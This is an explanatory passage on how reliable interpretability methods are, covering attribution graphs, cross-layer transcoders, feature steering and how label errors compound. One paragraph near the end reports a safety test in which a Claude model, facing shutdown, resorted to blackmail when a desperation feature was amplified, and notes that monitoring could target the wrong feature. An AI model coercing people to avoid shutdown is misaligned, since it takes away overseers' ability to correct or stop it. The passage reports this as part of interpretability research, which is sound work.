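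Even if only 5% of labels were wrong, independently of one another, a graph with 34 labelled features would have an 83% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, especially in a supernode whose other features had correct labels, but mislabelling the only feature that links two steps could change the whole explanation.

To measure how often labels fail, researchers could draw 200 features at random from published circuits and have two people label each one without seeing the original label or prompt. They could then test all the labels for precision and recall on new text. If 10% of the original labels failed, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The researchers would have to test separately whether each label correctly described the feature's effect on the output.

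## Can experiments on the model catch a wrong graph or a wrong label?

To test whether a feature has the effect that a graph shows, researchers need experiments on the original model, such as the one that changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Automated scores don't test this. How much a successful experiment proves depends on where researchers measure the effect and on whether they would have expected the same result from a wrong graph or label.

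### Changing a feature over a range of layers

Strengthening a CLT feature by adding its output vectors at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit in some direction at layer 2 and another at layer 3, and the model's own layer 3 normally produces the second unit in response to the first. If an experimenter adds both units and layer 3 still responds to the first, the total is 3 units instead of 2.

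Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance:

new output(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ), for every layer ℓ in the range

Here y(ℓ) is the MLP's output in the original run, a is the feature's activation, and d(ℓ) is the vector the feature writes to layer ℓ. The factor M sets the strength of the change, so M = 0 removes the feature and M = −1 reverses it. The MLP layers in the range keep these outputs whatever their input, so the change can't cause further changes there. Later MLP layers respond normally. The attention patterns usually stay at their original values throughout, so the experiment leaves out any effect on where heads attend.

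Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range, so it includes these further changes. But it has to encode and decode the model's state repeatedly, and the errors can build up.

### Effects that agree by construction

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a Dallas feature contributed 3 to a Texas feature's total input of 3.5. Reversing the Dallas feature turns the 3 into −3, so the total falls to −2.5 and the Texas feature switches off. If the range ends at the layer where the Texas feature reads, this result is guaranteed, because the experiment uses the same vectors and frozen attention patterns as the graph's edge. The result would be the same even if the model never used the Texas feature.

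Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are almost certain to confirm direct effects. If a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, an experiment on A will almost certainly confirm its effect on B, so only A's effects on C and on the word test the graph.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, effects beyond the range can differ from the graph because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect may not exist in the model. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. By that standard, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than the weakening of the Texas features.

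### How well do graphs predict the effects?

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn, over a range from its own layer to two layers later, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the feature's influence in the graph, counting all paths, was 0.72. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large.

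The comparison used absolute values, so it would have missed cases where one feature suppressed another but the graph showed it activating the other. Constrained patching also guarantees some of the agreement, at least for features within the range.

A stricter test compared how the internal states of the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same change. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In the 18-layer model, the similarity was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

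The differences grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and its size could become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly caused by the frozen normalisation, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction, but errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

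These results are hard to reconcile with the many successful experiments in the case studies. One likely reason for the difference is that those experiments mostly test whether a large change to a whole group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, which is much easier to predict than the exact response of every later layer.

### Reaching the same output by different steps

A graph can also be wrong because the transcoder reproduces the model's outputs by a different method from the one the model uses. The Copenhagen prompt may be an example, since the CLT graph leaves out the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other in the per-layer graph.

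If the original model does use this chain, weakening the Denmark signal halfway through should also weaken the Copenhagen signal in later layers. The CLT graph would predict no such effect, because its Copenhagen features have already written their whole contribution from layer 1. The CLT would then be mechanistically unfaithful, however accurately it reconstructed each layer. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model uses the chain.

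*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a case where the right mechanism is known. The original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Normally, a transcoder trained on this model learns the same method. But when 5% of the training examples were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised that list and produced the whole answer. The sparsity penalty rewards this because one active feature replaces three.

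The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature's activation equals the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and the feature writes that value to all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1), it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original model gives (0.9, 1, 1).

Olah therefore suggests training transcoders to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Matching it removed the memorising feature in the toy model but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder should ignore.

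Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely existing transcoders match the Jacobian in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, all six transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These were per-layer transcoders, so the problem isn't limited to CLTs.

### Are CLTs trained to skip steps?

Olah points out that a transcoder can't differ much from the model if it has to reproduce the model's state after every step. This safeguard is weaker for a CLT, because a feature at layer 1 can write a result that the model doesn't compute until layer 10. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (February 2026) argues that the usual training method rewards such shortcuts.

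The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to work out whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of the first two neurons outputs 1 if a and b differ, and one of the last two outputs 1 if c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

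Per-layer transcoders recovered these two steps. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT also reproduced every output perfectly, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its eight working features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly.

An experiment on the original model exposes this error. If the neuron in the second layer is removed, the model no longer produces the answer, even though the CLT has no active feature in that layer.

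The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a joined vector of length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, have lengths that add up to 9. The tanh in the penalty can widen the gap further. Once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers too therefore adds little to the penalty.

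The evidence from real models is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the CLT's top output came from features in the first two layers.

The graphs from the two kinds of transcoder also suggested different explanations of how Gemma-2 2B completes a well-known software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the model can't have memorised. The CLT graph had no corresponding features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

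One critic of the argument pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function, and asked whether a wrong circuit matters if its outputs are always right. Another wanted to see inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, on which the CLT and the original model give different answers. The researchers replied that two methods can agree on every input and still be different, like long multiplication and repeated addition. This is a fair point about what faithfulness means, but a failure on new inputs would be better evidence that the shortcut misleads people in practice.

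The proposed remedy is also uncertain. The researchers suggested penalising a feature's output vector at each layer separately, which would remove the discount for writing to many layers. Someone who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it hardly changed how active features were distributed over the layers. The discount may therefore explain only part of the imbalance.

The researchers note that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the CLT could be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong. But the steering result shows that the verb features affect the prediction, so an explanation that omits them is at least incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking a CLT's fidelity on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions from its circuits.

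### A wrong label can pass the test

Even if a graph has the right steps, an experiment may not show that they are labelled correctly. Steering a feature can confirm that it affects the output, but not what it represents.

Researchers first misread the 6-plus-9 feature, for example, as "the sum ends in 5". On 36+59, suppressing the feature should make the model less certain that the answer ends in 5, whichever label is right. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. This result fits either label, so it could not have exposed the mistake.

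Other experiments on the same sum support the overall structure of the graph. Reversing the features for a number's last digit suppressed the later features for the answer's last digit, but left those for the answer's approximate size mostly intact. Reversing the features for either number's approximate size suppressed the later features for the answer's approximate size, but left those for its last digit mostly intact. This is good evidence that the model works out the last digit and the approximate size separately.

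The exact answers are harder to interpret. Without the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. The same idea fails for the "ends in 9" features:

| Features reversed | Expected if the other digit is added to itself | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | 9 + 9 = 18, so 98 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 6 + 6 = 12, so 92 | 91 |

If the last digit were random, two attempts would have a 19% chance of producing at least one match. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have published it as striking confirmation.

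A feature in Goodfire's study of GPT-2 small shows how a label could pass an experiment on one task and mislead on others. When a prompt said that a war began in an odd year, the feature promoted even numbers and suppressed odd ones in the model's prediction of the year the war ended. An experiment on such prompts would support the label "say an even number". But in ordinary text, the feature was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general.

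### Groups, layers and strengths

The researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they run an experiment. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode at once, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for saying a word with A in second place had little effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its normal activation did have an effect.

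These choices make sense because a range that is too long can overwrite the steps through which a feature acts, and a single feature may be only a small part of a mechanism. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing one CLT feature at a time has no effect for most features. On average, only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma-2 2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. A failed experiment on one feature therefore doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant.

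But being free to choose the range also makes a wrong graph more likely to pass the test. Suppose a wrong graph has a 5% chance of producing a convincing effect in any one range. If someone tries ten independent ranges and reports the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. Neighbouring ranges usually give similar results, so the real increase would be smaller.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that they fixed their labels and groups beforehand, which rules out renaming a group to fit the result. But a control is still needed to find out how many other groups would have passed the same test.

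*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) provides such controls for Gemma-2 2B. Their program runs each feature in a graph on four or five related prompts, then labels and groups the features by fixed rules. They then suppressed the groups for one answer, such as the Dallas, Texas and Austin groups, and activated the groups for another. They ran 44,596 interventions and left the attention patterns free to change.

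For comparison, they used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. On US capitals, the labelled groups produced the intended answer for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. Choosing features for their influence in the graph, without regard to labels, gave only 4.2%. The results varied a lot between subjects:

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features |
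|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are the best results for each pair after a search over strengths and combinations of groups. The researchers also searched over strengths for the random features, so the large gap on US capitals is strong evidence that the labels contain information about what the features do.

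The test provides much less evidence about which features belong in a group, because two very different groupings can both pass. With Austin as the intended answer, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states, and groups that people had made succeeded for 38. Yet in the Dallas graph, the automatic groups contained 458 features and the human groups only 21.

### Two features for "green"

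In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic studied why features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active CLT features responded most strongly to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

The researchers found the difference by looking at the later features that each one feeds into. To identify these, they multiplied the direct weight between two features by a measure of how strongly the two are active together in ordinary text. This filters out connections in the weights that the model rarely uses. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, as in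 web design.

This led the researchers to ask for the hex value of green instead. On that prompt, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The label "green" was true of both features but too coarse to predict which one would matter on a given prompt. The failed experiment on the first prompt led to a more precise label, which the researchers could test on another prompt.

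They also tested whether this information helps in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average:

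| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, where guessing would give 3. The usual evidence for a label therefore barely helped predict which feature would steer the model, and the extra information helped only modestly. The researchers had chosen groups whose features looked alike, so the usual evidence would probably be more useful for ordinary features. Ten groups are also too few to measure the improvement precisely.

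The distinction can matter in safety tests. In a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, the researchers strengthened several features related to desperation. One made the model resort to blackmail, and the others had no effect. That one was connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. An auditor who relied on the usual descriptions might have monitored the wrong feature.

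### How label errors add up along a chain

An explanation that depends on several labels is less reliable than any one of them. If a chain has ten labels and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Experiments improve these odds only if wrong labels tend to fail them. Suppose right labels always pass, and that all ten labels in the chain have passed:

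| Share of wrong labels that pass | Chance that a label that passed is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| All (the test tells us nothing) | 90.0% | 35% |
| Nine in ten | 90.9% | 39% |
| Half | 94.7% | 58% |
| One in ten | 98.9% | 90% |

Nobody has measured this share for the labels in published graphs.

Real graphs may be more reliable than the simple calculation implies, since one wrong label in a supernode may be harmless and some conclusions depend on only two or three of the steps. A wrong label may also stand out because it doesn't fit its neighbours.

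They may also do worse, since labels in the middle layers are harder to get right and nine in ten could be too optimistic. The labels aren't independent either, because researchers use a feature's neighbours to decide what it means. In the extreme case where all ten labels are right or wrong together, the whole chain is right 90% of the time. In the other 10% of chains, every label would be wrong, but the chain might still look coherent.

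The most useful experiments are therefore those in which a plausible wrong label would lead to a wrong prediction. For example, suppose the 6-plus-9 feature were mislabelled "the sum ends in 5". Suppressing it on 36+59 wouldn't reveal the error, because both labels fit that sum. A better test is to suppress it on 37+58, which also ends in 5 but doesn't activate the feature.
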